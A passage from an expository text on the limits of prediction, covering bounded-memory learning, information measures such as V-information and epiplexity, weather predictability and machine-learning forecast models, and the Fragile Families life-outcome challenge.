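Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, measured the information shared by the two halves of a passage. One of their methods compares how well a language model predicts the second half when given the correct first half and when given one from another passage. In old books and Wikipedia, the shared information grew as a power of the passage's length over thousands of tokens (words and word fragments). Earlier estimates of the exponent ranged from 0.5 to 0.95 and relied on short texts or methods with known biases.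 Chen and colleagues think their methods probably underestimate it.

The proof of the short-memory theorem still gives a limit in this case, because step 2 needs only the information that the past shares with the next ℓ observations. If that information grows as ℓ^β, the average extra loss is at most proportional to ℓ^β/ℓ. With a fixed I, doubling the window halves the limit. With β = 0.5, halving it takes a window four times as long, and with β = 0.8, one 32 times as long. A longer memory still helps, but each further improvement takes a larger increase in memory.

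### Rare errors that the average hides

An agent can have a very low average loss and still fail when an old fact matters. Suppose an agent learns a random four-digit code and needs it once, 10,000 observations later. If it has forgotten the code, it can only guess, and its loss on that prediction is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Averaged over 10,000 predictions, this is only about 0.001 bits each, so a test based on average loss would hardly distinguish this agent from one that remembers the code.

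The short-memory theorem allows many such failures. In the example with 1,024 states, it guaranteed an average extra loss of at most 0.1 bits per prediction, or 100 bits over 1,000 predictions. The agent could meet that guarantee and still do no better than a coin flip on 100 yes-or-no questions that the ideal forecaster answers with certainty.

Sharan and colleagues suggest reading their theorem as "a kind of negative result" for tasks such as understanding a story. If a predictor that uses only a short window of recent observations scores well on average error, then average error is a poor test of whether a system can use the distant past. For other tasks, such as financial forecasting, they consider average error a sensible measure and the theorem good news.

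*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) reports that in about 80 to 90% of the contexts tested, the last 32 to 96 tokens were enough for a language model to predict the next token correctly and confidently, even in government reports and book chapters. Most of the average loss therefore depends on local information, and progress on the contexts that need more can be hard to see in that average.

Scheibner and colleagues found that a long context also improves the prediction of some tokens much more than others. As the context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, while the uncertainty of the rest fell slightly. The two effects contributed about equally to the average improvement, so part of that small improvement came from large gains on a few tokens.

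Sharan and colleagues propose detecting these failures by scoring predictions only at selected moments, as a question-answering test does, or by giving more weight to uncommon words. They warn that their argument may extend to some of these measures. Someone also has to decide which predictions matter, since log loss doesn't reflect the consequences of an error.

### Information that is present but unusable

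The ideal forecaster described so far can use everything in the record, but a computer with limited time can't. For example, suppose an army is equally likely to attack from the north or the south, and its opponent intercepts an encrypted order that gives the direction. The army used a basic form of RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. With unlimited time, the opponent could encrypt every possible order until one matched the intercepted message, so the message carries one bit of Shannon information about the direction. But an opponent who can't break the cipher would still give each direction a 50% chance after reading it.

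Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that takes this into account, called V-information. V is the set of predictors that an agent is able to use. Define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve on Y when given X, and H_V(Y) as the lowest it can achieve without X. Then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

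Xu and colleagues require that the agent always be able to ignore X, so V-information is never negative. V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only certain linear predictors, V-information equals the share of variance explained in regression, multiplied by the total variance.

The encrypted order gives the opponent about zero bits of V-information, and the decrypted order gives one. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although it can't add Shannon information. The loss from a missing variable also depends on whether the agent can use that variable. By the formula at the start of this section, an opponent without the intercepted order would lose one bit, but an opponent who can't decrypt the order actually loses about zero bits.

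V-information also depends on direction, whereas ordinary mutual information is the same in both directions. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. The primes therefore provide a great deal of usable information about the product, while the product provides very little about the primes.

The main weakness of V-information is that someone has to specify V, and nobody knows exactly which predictors a person or a large neural network can use. Xu and colleagues see making this assumption explicit as an advantage. If V isn't too complex, they can also estimate V-information from samples with a guaranteed margin of error, which is difficult for mutual information when the data have many dimensions.

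V-information requires a particular target, such as the direction of an attack. Epiplexity, the measure that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* introduces, requires only the data and a time limit. Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimizes

length of the program + average log loss on the data

with both in bits. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, the structure that the observer can learn. The remaining log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer.

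A string of random bits has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Time-bounded entropy differs most from Shannon entropy for the output of pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret key into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from random bits. If the key has 256 bits and the output has a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. For an observer with limited time and no key, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, and the output has almost no structure that the observer can learn.

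Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi, Qiu and their co-authors estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. A simple estimate adds up, over the course of training, how far the network's loss is above its final level. A dataset gets a high value if the network keeps learning from it for a long time. A more rigorous method measures how much information one network needs in order to learn to imitate another.

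Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some data can be proved to have an epiplexity that grows at least with the logarithm of their size. This proven growth is still much slower than the growth measured in natural data. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure an observer learns will help with a particular task, such as predicting where the army will attack.

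## What should an agent with limited memory keep?

An agent with limited memory should keep the parts of its past that best predict what it needs to know, and as little else as possible. These two aims conflict, because a more detailed summary usually predicts better but takes up more memory.

The bus that runs late in the rain and on match days shows the trade. Suppose a passenger learns in the morning whether it is raining and whether there is a match, but has to forecast the delay in the evening from a short note. Here are some notes the passenger could write:

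| Note | Bits about the day | Bits about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Whether there is a match | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Whether it is a rainy match day | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| How many of the two apply (none, one or both) | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| Both facts in full | 2.00 | 0.29 |

Recording whether a day has both rain and a match takes less memory than recording whether there is a match, and it predicts the delay better. The answer is usually no, so it takes less than one bit on average, and a yes identifies the days when a delay is most likely. Recording how many of the two occurred predicts the delay nearly as well as recording each separately. The count leaves out only which one occurred when there was just one, and the chance of delay is fairly similar with rain alone (30%) and a match alone (50%).

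### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this trade into a general problem. Call the information the agent has X, the thing it wants to predict Y, and its summary T. The agent chooses a rule for turning X into T, possibly with some randomness, that minimizes

I(T; X) − β × I(T; Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary retains about X, which the agent tries to keep small. The second contains the number of bits the summary provides about Y, which the agent tries to make large. β is the number of bits the agent will store, at most, to gain one bit about Y. For an agent with limited memory, X is its past and Y is its future.

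*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) states the problem without β, as finding the summary with the fewest bits about X among those that provide at least α bits about Y.

If the passenger can choose only from the table, writing nothing is best when β is below about 3.8. The rainy-match-day note is best from there to about 12, the count is best from about 12 to about 33, and recording both facts is best above that. Recording only whether there is a match is never best. Allowing notes written partly at random could shift these thresholds.

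One reason to measure a summary's benefit by mutual information is that, under log loss, I(T; Y) is exactly how much the summary reduces the best forecaster's average loss. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the original choice of this measure seems to have rested on intuition, and the connection with log loss came later.

To solve the problem, the agent needs to know how X and Y are related. Tishby and colleagues give a procedure that starts with a guess and improves it step by step. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* points out that they do not address how quickly it converges. The procedure also takes all of X as given, whereas an agent with limited memory has to build its summary as it goes.

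### Remembering a changing quantity

Wen and colleagues solve this harder problem for a model agent that has at most B bits of memory and predicts a hidden quantity θ from noisy readings. In the simplest version, θ at each step is a fixed fraction of its previous value plus a random shock. The agent's error is the squared difference between its prediction and the true value.

An agent with no memory can only predict the long-run average of θ, so its mean squared error is the variance of θ, written Σ. An agent with unlimited memory can use the Kalman filter, a standard method that combines all past readings into the best possible estimate. Its error, M, is above zero because the readings are noisy and θ keeps changing. In the long run, the lowest error an agent with B bits can achieve is

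M + (Σ − M) / 4^B

If M is 0.2 and the other part, Σ − M, is 0.8, the error is 1.0 with no memory, 0.4 with one bit, 0.25 with two and about 0.21 with three. After that, more memory hardly helps, and the agent would gain more from a better sensor. (Wen and colleagues describe B as a number of bits, but their formula has e^(−2B) in place of 1/4^B, which is correct for natural units of about 1.44 bits each.)

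The proof splits the agent's error into two parts. The first is the difference between θ and the Kalman filter's estimate, which no amount of memory can reduce. The second is the difference between that estimate and the agent's prediction. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the agent's mean squared error is the sum of their mean squares. The estimate has variance Σ − M, and for a normally distributed quantity, each bit of information can at best halve the typical size of the error, which divides its mean square by four.

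Wen and colleagues prove that when there is only one quantity to track, an agent that updates its memory without consulting its old readings does as well as one that can reread its whole history before writing each summary. Small inaccuracies don't build up, because each update shrinks the noise already in memory to no more than the best achievable level.

B limits the average amount of information in memory, which is easier to analyse than a hard limit on its size. With one bit, the optimal agent stores three quarters of the best estimate plus random noise. A memory with a single binary digit could store only one of two values, such as whether the estimate is above or below average. In the example, this would give an error of 0.49 instead of 0.40, even if the agent could compute the best estimate afresh at every step. Wen and colleagues note that the difference between the two kinds of limit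 becomes small at large scale.

### Dividing memory between several quantities

When an agent tracks several independent quantities, it should give each small piece of memory to the quantity that has the most error left that memory can reduce. Suppose there are two quantities, with reducible errors of 4 and 1, and the agent has one bit of memory. Giving the whole bit to the first quantity reduces its error to 1, for a total error of 2. Splitting the bit evenly halves both errors, for a total of 2.5.

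After the first bit, both errors equal 1, so the agent should split any further memory evenly. A second bit brings both down to 0.5. In general, the agent picks a common error level and gives each quantity just enough memory to bring its error down to that level. Quantities whose errors start below that level get no memory.

One of Wen and colleagues' examples has 300 quantities. At each step, 100 of them keep 99% of their value, 100 keep 95% and 100 keep 90%. The errors that memory can reduce are about 50, 9.6 and 4.7 for each quantity in the three groups. The allocation rule gives all of the first 118 bits to the slowest group, because information about a slowly changing quantity stays useful for longer. The fastest group gets nothing until the agent has about 223 bits.

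The agent should give the most memory to the quantities for which memory reduces error most, and these are not always the ones it is most uncertain about. In another example, all the quantities change in the same way, but the agent measures some of them much less accurately. Memory can reduce the error by about 10.2 for each well-measured quantity but only 3.3 for each of the worst-measured ones. The agent remains most uncertain about the badly measured quantities, but its readings give it little information about them to remember.

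The rule can also account for stakes. If errors in one quantity do five times as much harm as equal errors in another, the agent multiplies that quantity's error by five before comparing. In the example with errors of 4 and 1, if the second quantity has the higher stakes, its error counts as 5 and the agent gives it memory first.

Dividing memory among quantities that influence each other is harder. Wen and colleagues found that a linked pair should get more than twice as much memory as a single quantity, especially when memory is scarce. But their proof requires conditions that don't hold when the total memory is very small, and the best division in those cases is unknown.

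All these results assume that θ follows a linear rule, that the noise is normally distributed and that the agent only makes predictions. The most important assumption is that the agent already knows the true dynamics, including how quickly each quantity changes and how noisy each sensor is. This knowledge doesn't count towards B. An agent that had to learn the dynamics would also need memory to store them, and while learning, it wouldn't know which quantities were most worth remembering.

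### Information that becomes relevant later

An agent that is still learning may need far more memory than its final knowledge will take up. Suppose it sees a stream of records, each with 1,000 yes-or-no answers, from 100 groups of people. In each group, one answer is always the same and the others are random. The agent needs only about 11 bits per group to store which answer is fixed and whether it is yes or no. But after one record from a group, any of the 1,000 answers could be the fixed one. Each further record rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so an agent that wants to find the fixed answer from about ten records has to start by storing nearly all the answers it sees.

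*Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models* (Brown, Bun and Smith, 2022) proves that no method avoids this for a family of similar problems. If each example has d bits and the final answer takes κ bits, an agent that learns from close to the smallest possible number of examples needs memory on the order of d × κ bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about enough to store every example. For the 100 groups, the agent needs roughly 100,000 bits of memory to find an answer of about 1,100 bits.

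With ten times as many examples, the minimum memory in the theorem falls to a tenth, because an agent can check some of the candidates first and the rest later. The theorem applies only to agents that see each example once, but Brown and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for agents that see the data several times. They suggest this may help explain why engineers often train a large neural network and then cut it down to a smaller one. The larger network has room for information whose relevance becomes clear only later in training.

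The information bottleneck is therefore a better guide for an agent that already knows how its past relates to its future than for one that is still learning this.

### Telling two coins apart

Memory can limit accuracy even when the agent has unlimited data. Suppose an agent has to work out whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. An agent that could keep a full count of heads and tails would eventually be almost certain. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) asked how well an agent can do if its memory has only m states and it moves between them after each flip by a fixed rule.

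They found the exact limit. If π₀ and π₁ are the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses, the long-run probability of error cannot fall below

[2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1] / (γ^(m−1) − 1)

provided that neither hypothesis starts out so likely that the agent should always guess it. Here γ measures how strong a single observation can be. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with the first coin, and tails is 1.5 times as likely with the second, so γ = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. With equal priors, the formula simplifies to

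1 / (1 + 1.5^(m−1))

The minimum error is about 0.40 with two states, 0.16 with five and 0.03 with ten. Each additional state multiplies the odds of being right by 1.5. Since b bits provide 2^b states, an agent that uses its memory well can be very accurate with only a few bits. Five bits give 32 states and a minimum error of about one in 290,000.

To get close to this limit, the agent arranges its states in a line and moves one step up after heads and one step down after tails. It guesses the first coin when its state is in the upper half of the line and the second coin when its state is in the lower half. At either end, it steps back with only a small probability δ when it sees evidence against its current guess.

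*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) works through the case with three states. If the agent always steps back when it sees contrary evidence (δ = 1), it spends much of its time in the middle state, where it has no idea which coin is being flipped, and it is wrong 37% of the time. With δ = 0.1 the error falls to 32%, and it approaches 31% as δ approaches zero. But if δ is exactly zero, the agent stays at whichever end it reaches first. Starting in the middle, it would decide after one flip and be wrong 40% of the time. There is therefore no best value of δ, because for any positive value, a smaller positive value does better.

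A smaller δ also makes the agent take longer to correct an early mistake. This delay doesn't affect the theorem's result because the theorem assumes unlimited flips. In practice, an agent would want to know the lowest error it can achieve with a given amount of memory and number of flips. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, know of no non-trivial problem for which anyone has worked out this full trade-off.

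The agent needs a source of randomness to step back with probability δ. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, show that for any memory size, there are problems in which every rule without randomness does little better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness. The two results are consistent because that number can be very large in some problems.

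The agent must also use the same rule at every step. Berg and colleagues point out that three states would be enough to make the error arbitrarily small if the agent could consult a clock that didn't count as memory. But a clock that counted a million flips would need about 20 bits of memory.

Storing the most recent flips instead would be a poor use of the agent's memory. With eight states, it could store the last three flips and guess the coin by majority, which gives an error of 0.35. The best eight-state rule has an error just above 0.055. As the short-memory theorem implies, the recent past is enough to predict the next flip almost as well as possible, but only because knowing the coin reduces the average loss on that prediction by just 0.03 bits.

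### Biases that can be optimal

An agent that follows the best rule for a small memory can look biased to someone who sees all the evidence. The economist Andrea Wilson based a theory of human bias on this idea in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, a working paper (Wilson, 2003) that was later published (Wilson, 2014).

In the 2003 model, a person receives a series of signals that has a small fixed probability of ending at each step, and has to make a decision when it ends. As this probability approaches zero, the best rule increasingly resembles Hellman and Cover's, and the chance of a correct decision approaches their limit. With five memory states and signals that are right 60% of the time, that limit is about 84%. Someone who never left an end state after reaching it would be right 69% of the time.

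Suppose this person starts in the middle state and receives two signals in favour of some claim. They move to the top state, where they believe the claim with probability 0.84. This is the correct probability for someone who knows only that their memory is in the top state. A Bayesian who remembered both signals would believe the claim with probability 0.69, so the person seems overconfident by comparison. If favourable signals later outnumber unfavourable ones by 20, the Bayesian's belief exceeds 0.999 while the person's is still 0.84, so the person then seems too cautious.

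Once the person reaches an end state, they ignore almost all contrary signals. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what a person already believes. Early signals therefore count for too much over a short period. Over a very long one, the person leaves the end state and forgets how they first got there, so the latest signals count for too much instead.

The same evidence can also make two people disagree more. Wilson's example has four memory states, from 1 (most doubtful of the claim) to 4 (most convinced). Ann starts in state 2 and Bob in state 3, and both receive one signal against the claim followed by two in favour. Ann moves to state 1 after the first signal and most likely ignores the other two. Bob moves down to state 2 and then up to state 4. Each is now more convinced of their original view, whereas two Bayesians would both have become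 slightly more convinced of the claim.

Leung extends this kind of model to more than two possibilities and finds that it can be best to ignore some of them. For example, a doctor might have three memory states and a patient who is equally likely to have any of three diseases. Each test result names the true disease half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the doctor always goes by the latest result, the diagnosis is right 50% of the time. If the doctor ignores the third disease and uses all three states to distinguish the other two, the diagnosis can be right almost 80% of the time for those two and never for the third, which averages to a slightly better 53%.

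In this comparison, the doctor does better by ignoring one of the three diseases as long as each test result is less than three times as likely when the patient has the disease it names as when the patient has another. The doctor should consider all three if the tests are more accurate than that, or if missing the third disease would be much worse than missing the others.

Savage limited his theory to what he called small worlds. Leung uses the term for worlds with few possibilities relative to the agent's memory states. In a small world, the agent almost always chooses as a Bayesian would, and ignoring a possibility is never optimal. In a big world, ignoring a possibility can be optimal, and the resulting behavior may look like a familiar bias. For example, a worker who never considers that their own ability might be low will blame a team's failures on a colleague, who may blame the worker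 for the same reason. Two people with the same initial beliefs can disagree forever about the same public evidence if one has more memory than the other.

### Do people fit these models?

There is little direct evidence that limited memory causes these biases in people. Wilson relies mainly on older experiments that found the biases but didn't show what caused them. In one from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment and gave them all the same studies on whether it deters crime. Nearly all the supporters became more convinced that it does, and the opponents became more convinced that it does not. This fits the story of Ann and Bob but doesn't show that memory was the cause. Wilson also mentions a model by Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag that produces confirmation bias by simply assuming that people interpret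 new evidence in light of what they already believe.

Leung also argues mostly from resemblance. He calls optimal ignorance "reminiscent" of several documented biases and says that a person who ignores a possibility is "observationally indistinguishable" from one who is overconfident. He cites experiments to support modelling people with a limited number of memory states, but people could have such a memory without using it in the way he calls optimal. A more direct test would vary how many possibilities people have to tell apart, or how much they can remember, and check whether the biases change as the theory predicts.

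It is also unclear how people would find the optimal rule. Leung shows that, with more than two possibilities, the problem is generally too hard to solve exactly, even for a theorist with full knowledge of the signals. People might still find a good rule through trial and error, and *Recurrent neural networks with imperfect memory show confirmation bias* provides some evidence that machines can. The networks received a series of samples, chose which side of a boundary the average lay on, and then estimated the average. Their training rewarded only accurate estimates. When their memory was noisy, networks that had access to their earlier choice learned to rely on it, which biased their estimates towards that choice. They still made smaller errors than networks without access to it, because the choice preserved some of the information that the noise had destroyed.

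## Why do some things stay hard to predict even with a great deal of data?

Even with unlimited memory and data, an agent can base its predictions only on what it measures. If two situations look the same in its records but turn out differently, it has to make the same prediction for both and will be wrong about at least one. Irreducible error is the error this leaves in even the best possible predictions from a given set of measurements.

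### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

X is the set of measurements, Y is the outcome, f(X) is the prediction, and E is an average over cases. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which is how much outcomes vary among cases with identical measurements. The second term is the learning error, which is how far the prediction is from the average outcome in those cases.

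The passenger who can see the weather but not the football fixtures has both kinds of error. Suppose a late bus counts as 1 and a punctual one as 0. On rainy days the bus is late 60% of the time, so the best forecast is 0.6 and its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. On dry days the bus is late 30% of the time, so the error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The irreducible error is the average of the two, 0.225, however many days the passenger records. A passenger who has seen only ten rainy days must also estimate the 60% from those ten, which adds an average of 0.024 to the error on rainy days. After a thousand rainy days, this learning error has almost disappeared.

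Irreducible error can still fall if the agent measures something new. If the passenger also checks the fixture list, the error drops from 0.225 to 0.16. But new measurements can increase the learning error, just as a longer memory window can, because they leave the agent with fewer past examples of each situation.

Researchers often report squared error as R², which is 0 for a forecaster who always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best forecast from the weather alone has an R² of 0.09. Adding the fixture list raises it only to 0.35, even though the passenger then knows the true chance of a delay every day. A forecast can therefore have a low R² even when it uses all the relevant information in the measurements.

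### How small errors limit weather forecasts

Meteorologists know the physical laws that govern the atmosphere, but they can only estimate its current state. Small errors in that estimate tend to grow exponentially. If they grow at a rate λ, an initial error reaches the largest error a user can tolerate after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days, so λ = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the initial temperature error is 0.1°C and a forecast is useful until the error reaches 3.2°C, the error can double five times, so the forecast lasts ten days. Each halving of the initial error adds two days, so a 30-day forecast would need an initial error of about 0.0001°C.

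This would be extremely difficult, but the formula sets no upper limit on how far ahead someone could forecast. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that such a limit exists. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969), he proposed that no observer could distinguish certain fluids that follow exact laws from fluids that behave partly at random.

The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide. Lorenz argued that errors in small motions double faster than errors in large ones, and that they spread to larger motions. Observing smaller motions removes some of the error, but errors remain in the still smaller motions that are not observed, and these grow even faster. Each improvement in the observations therefore adds less to how far ahead the weather can be predicted than the one before.

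*Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives a simple calculation of this effect. Let k be the wavenumber, which doubles when the size of a motion halves, and let E(k) be the energy of the motions at that wavenumber. The time that errors take to spread to motions twice as large is roughly

t(k) = k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2)

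If the energy falls as k^(−5/3), as in the case Lorenz emphasized, t(k) is proportional to k^(−2/3). Each halving in size then cuts the time to 63% of its previous value. Suppose errors take three days to spread from motions 1,000 km wide to motions 2,000 km wide. The total time they take to reach 2,000 km depends on where they start:

| Size at which errors start | Days until they reach 2,000 km |
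|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 3.0 |
| 500 km | 4.9 |
| 250 km | 6.1 |
| 125 km | 6.8 |
| About 1 km | 8.06 |
| Any size, however small | At most 8.11 |

Refining observations from a scale of 1,000 km to 500 km extends the forecast by almost two days, but all further refinement below 1 km adds only about an hour in total. If the energy instead fell with wavenumber k as k^(−3) or faster, each halving of the scale would add at least as much time as the one before, and there would be no limit to how far ahead one could forecast.

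The general idea is widely accepted, but Lorenz's own model is less so. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with the k^(−5/3) spectrum. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also question how often errors in the smallest motions are what spoil a forecast. In simulations of two winter storms, the largest errors were in the largest motions from the start, which suggests that those errors may often spoil a forecast before errors in the smallest motions have time to spread.

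Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees predictability eventually runs out but does not give the rate. He also observed that if measurements cannot distinguish the true starting state from other possible ones, we cannot say which later state will follow. This is irreducible error as Lundberg and colleagues define it, because the measurements are identical but the outcomes differ.

### How far forecasts reach

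Meteorologists often score a forecast by how well its predicted departures from normal conditions correlate with the actual ones. By convention, a forecast is useful as long as this correlation is at least 0.6. The scores below are for forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. About half of the atmosphere's mass lies below that height. These scores show how well forecasts predict large weather patterns, not rain in a particular town.

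Engineers have trained neural networks to forecast the weather from about 40 years of records, and these networks now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained a network whose forecasts were useful for 9.1 days. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports the largest gain in forecast skill in over a decade.

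The usual estimate of the ultimate limit on weather forecasting is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. A 2019 study estimated that reducing today's starting errors to a tenth of their size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other researchers ran detailed models twice from almost identical states and found that the two runs stopped diverging after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts can extend skill to about 23 days because some errors cancel.

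These limits apply to day-to-day weather. Ocean temperatures change much more slowly, and ECMWF reports that its seasonal forecasts did well at predicting the Pacific's 2024 shift from its warm phase, El Niño, to its cool phase, La Niña.

### The claim of skill beyond 30 days

Vonich and Hakim argue that the atmosphere is predictable for much longer than two weeks. They used GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the input for the next. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state so that the forecast better matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about the size of the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

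After this fitting, the squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and still had statistically detectable skill at 33 days.

No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting state. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. When they applied the average adjustment to every case, the error fell by only 1 to 2%, so almost all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each case, which they could find only by looking at the later weather.

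The fitted states may work so well because they are closer to the true state of the atmosphere, in which case better instruments might one day find them. Or they may work by compensating for GraphCast's mistakes. This second explanation is plausible because small differences between two GraphCast runs double about once a day, and so grow about a thousandfold in ten days. Someone who already knows the later weather can therefore correct the forecast with small, precise changes to the starting state. Longer fits required such fine adjustments that Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic.

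They tested this by giving the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design. At four days, the fitted states reduced the squared error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Some of the improvement therefore carries over, but some is specific to GraphCast. Part of the difference may come from moving the states between models, since Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times that GraphCast uses and works on a finer grid.

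The strongest evidence that the adjustments are genuine corrections is that the average adjustment makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements independently suggest that the standard weather records underestimate part of this flow. Vonich and Hakim conclude that errors in small motions, though they grow fast, may have only a weak effect on large motions. If they are right, Lorenz's mechanism matters much less for large weather patterns than most meteorologists think.

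### Do the networks get error growth right?

GraphCast alone is not enough to settle this, because it does not reproduce the fast growth of very small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. Its grid points are about 100 km apart, so it leaves out the motions in which errors grow fastest. Tobias Selz and George Craig had already found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather also lacks this fast growth.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables representing large weather patterns and 256 fast ones representing small motions. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but very small errors grew too slowly in those forecasts. Networks trained on all the variables at closely spaced times reproduced the fast error growth, but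 their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

In the networks that were given only the slow variables, the growth rate λ was about an eighth of its true value. According to the horizon formula, forecasts with the same initial error would then appear to last about eight times as long. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think such networks forecast well because they learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without taking on the errors in the small motions. This helps with practical forecasting but makes the networks a poor guide to how predictable the atmosphere is.

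The same pattern appears in Pangu-Weather, which uses separate networks for different time steps. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts are useful for 9.3 days and small errors grow slowly. With one-hour steps, small errors grow much faster and the forecasts are useful for only 2 days. Some of that drop may have a simpler cause, since a one-hour network must run 24 times to cover a day and can add a new mistake each time.

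Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to run the weather backwards, and its predictions were useful for 6.5 days. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, where friction and mixing erase differences between states, so tiny errors grow very quickly when the equations run in reverse. The network's success suggests that it learned a smoother system than the real one.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared 50 forecasts from each of four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. All the forecasts started on the same day in June 2021. They diverged realistically in patterns 4,000 km wide or more. In patterns about 400 km wide, forecasts from three of the models already differed as much as they could at the start, so they could not show the early growth of differences. Forecasts from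 the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with differences less than a tenth as large, but these never grew to the expected level. This last result comes from one model and one date, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the other tests.

Vonich and Hakim can reply that they compared GraphCast's forecasts with the real weather, so its long-range skill is more than agreement with the smoother weather it simulates. But they also fitted the starting states to that real weather. Running those starting states in a detailed physics-based model, which they suggest as future work, would be a stronger test.

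### The Fragile Families Challenge

A weather forecast fails because existing but unobserved details grow until they matter. Forecasts of people's lives can also fail because the decisive event happens after the last measurement or goes unrecorded.

The best-known test of such forecasts is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, and had also tested the children, visited their homes and surveyed their teachers.

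The organizers gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. Participants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance ("grit"), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. They could see these outcomes for half of the families. The organizers kept the outcomes for the other half hidden, so nobody could do well by fitting a model to the answers.

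None of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions came close to predicting any outcome accurately. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For well-calibrated predictions, an R² of 0.2 means a correlation of about 0.45 with the actual outcomes, which is below the minimum at which meteorologists consider a forecast useful.

The organizers also built a model with only four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse.

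*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² values for the yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because the outcomes differed in how common they were. Only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a tenth of families had a 30% risk of eviction and the others had a risk of about 3%. A model that knew every family's exact risk would have an R² of only about 0.11, although it could identify a group with nine times the risk of the rest. A model with an R² of 0.05 can therefore still be useful for deciding where to offer help, even though it cannot predict well whether a particular family will lose its home.

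The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For each outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, and all the teams found the same families hard to predict. This could mean that most of the error was irreducible. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable six years ahead. But all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, so they may also have had the same learning error.

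### Where the error came from

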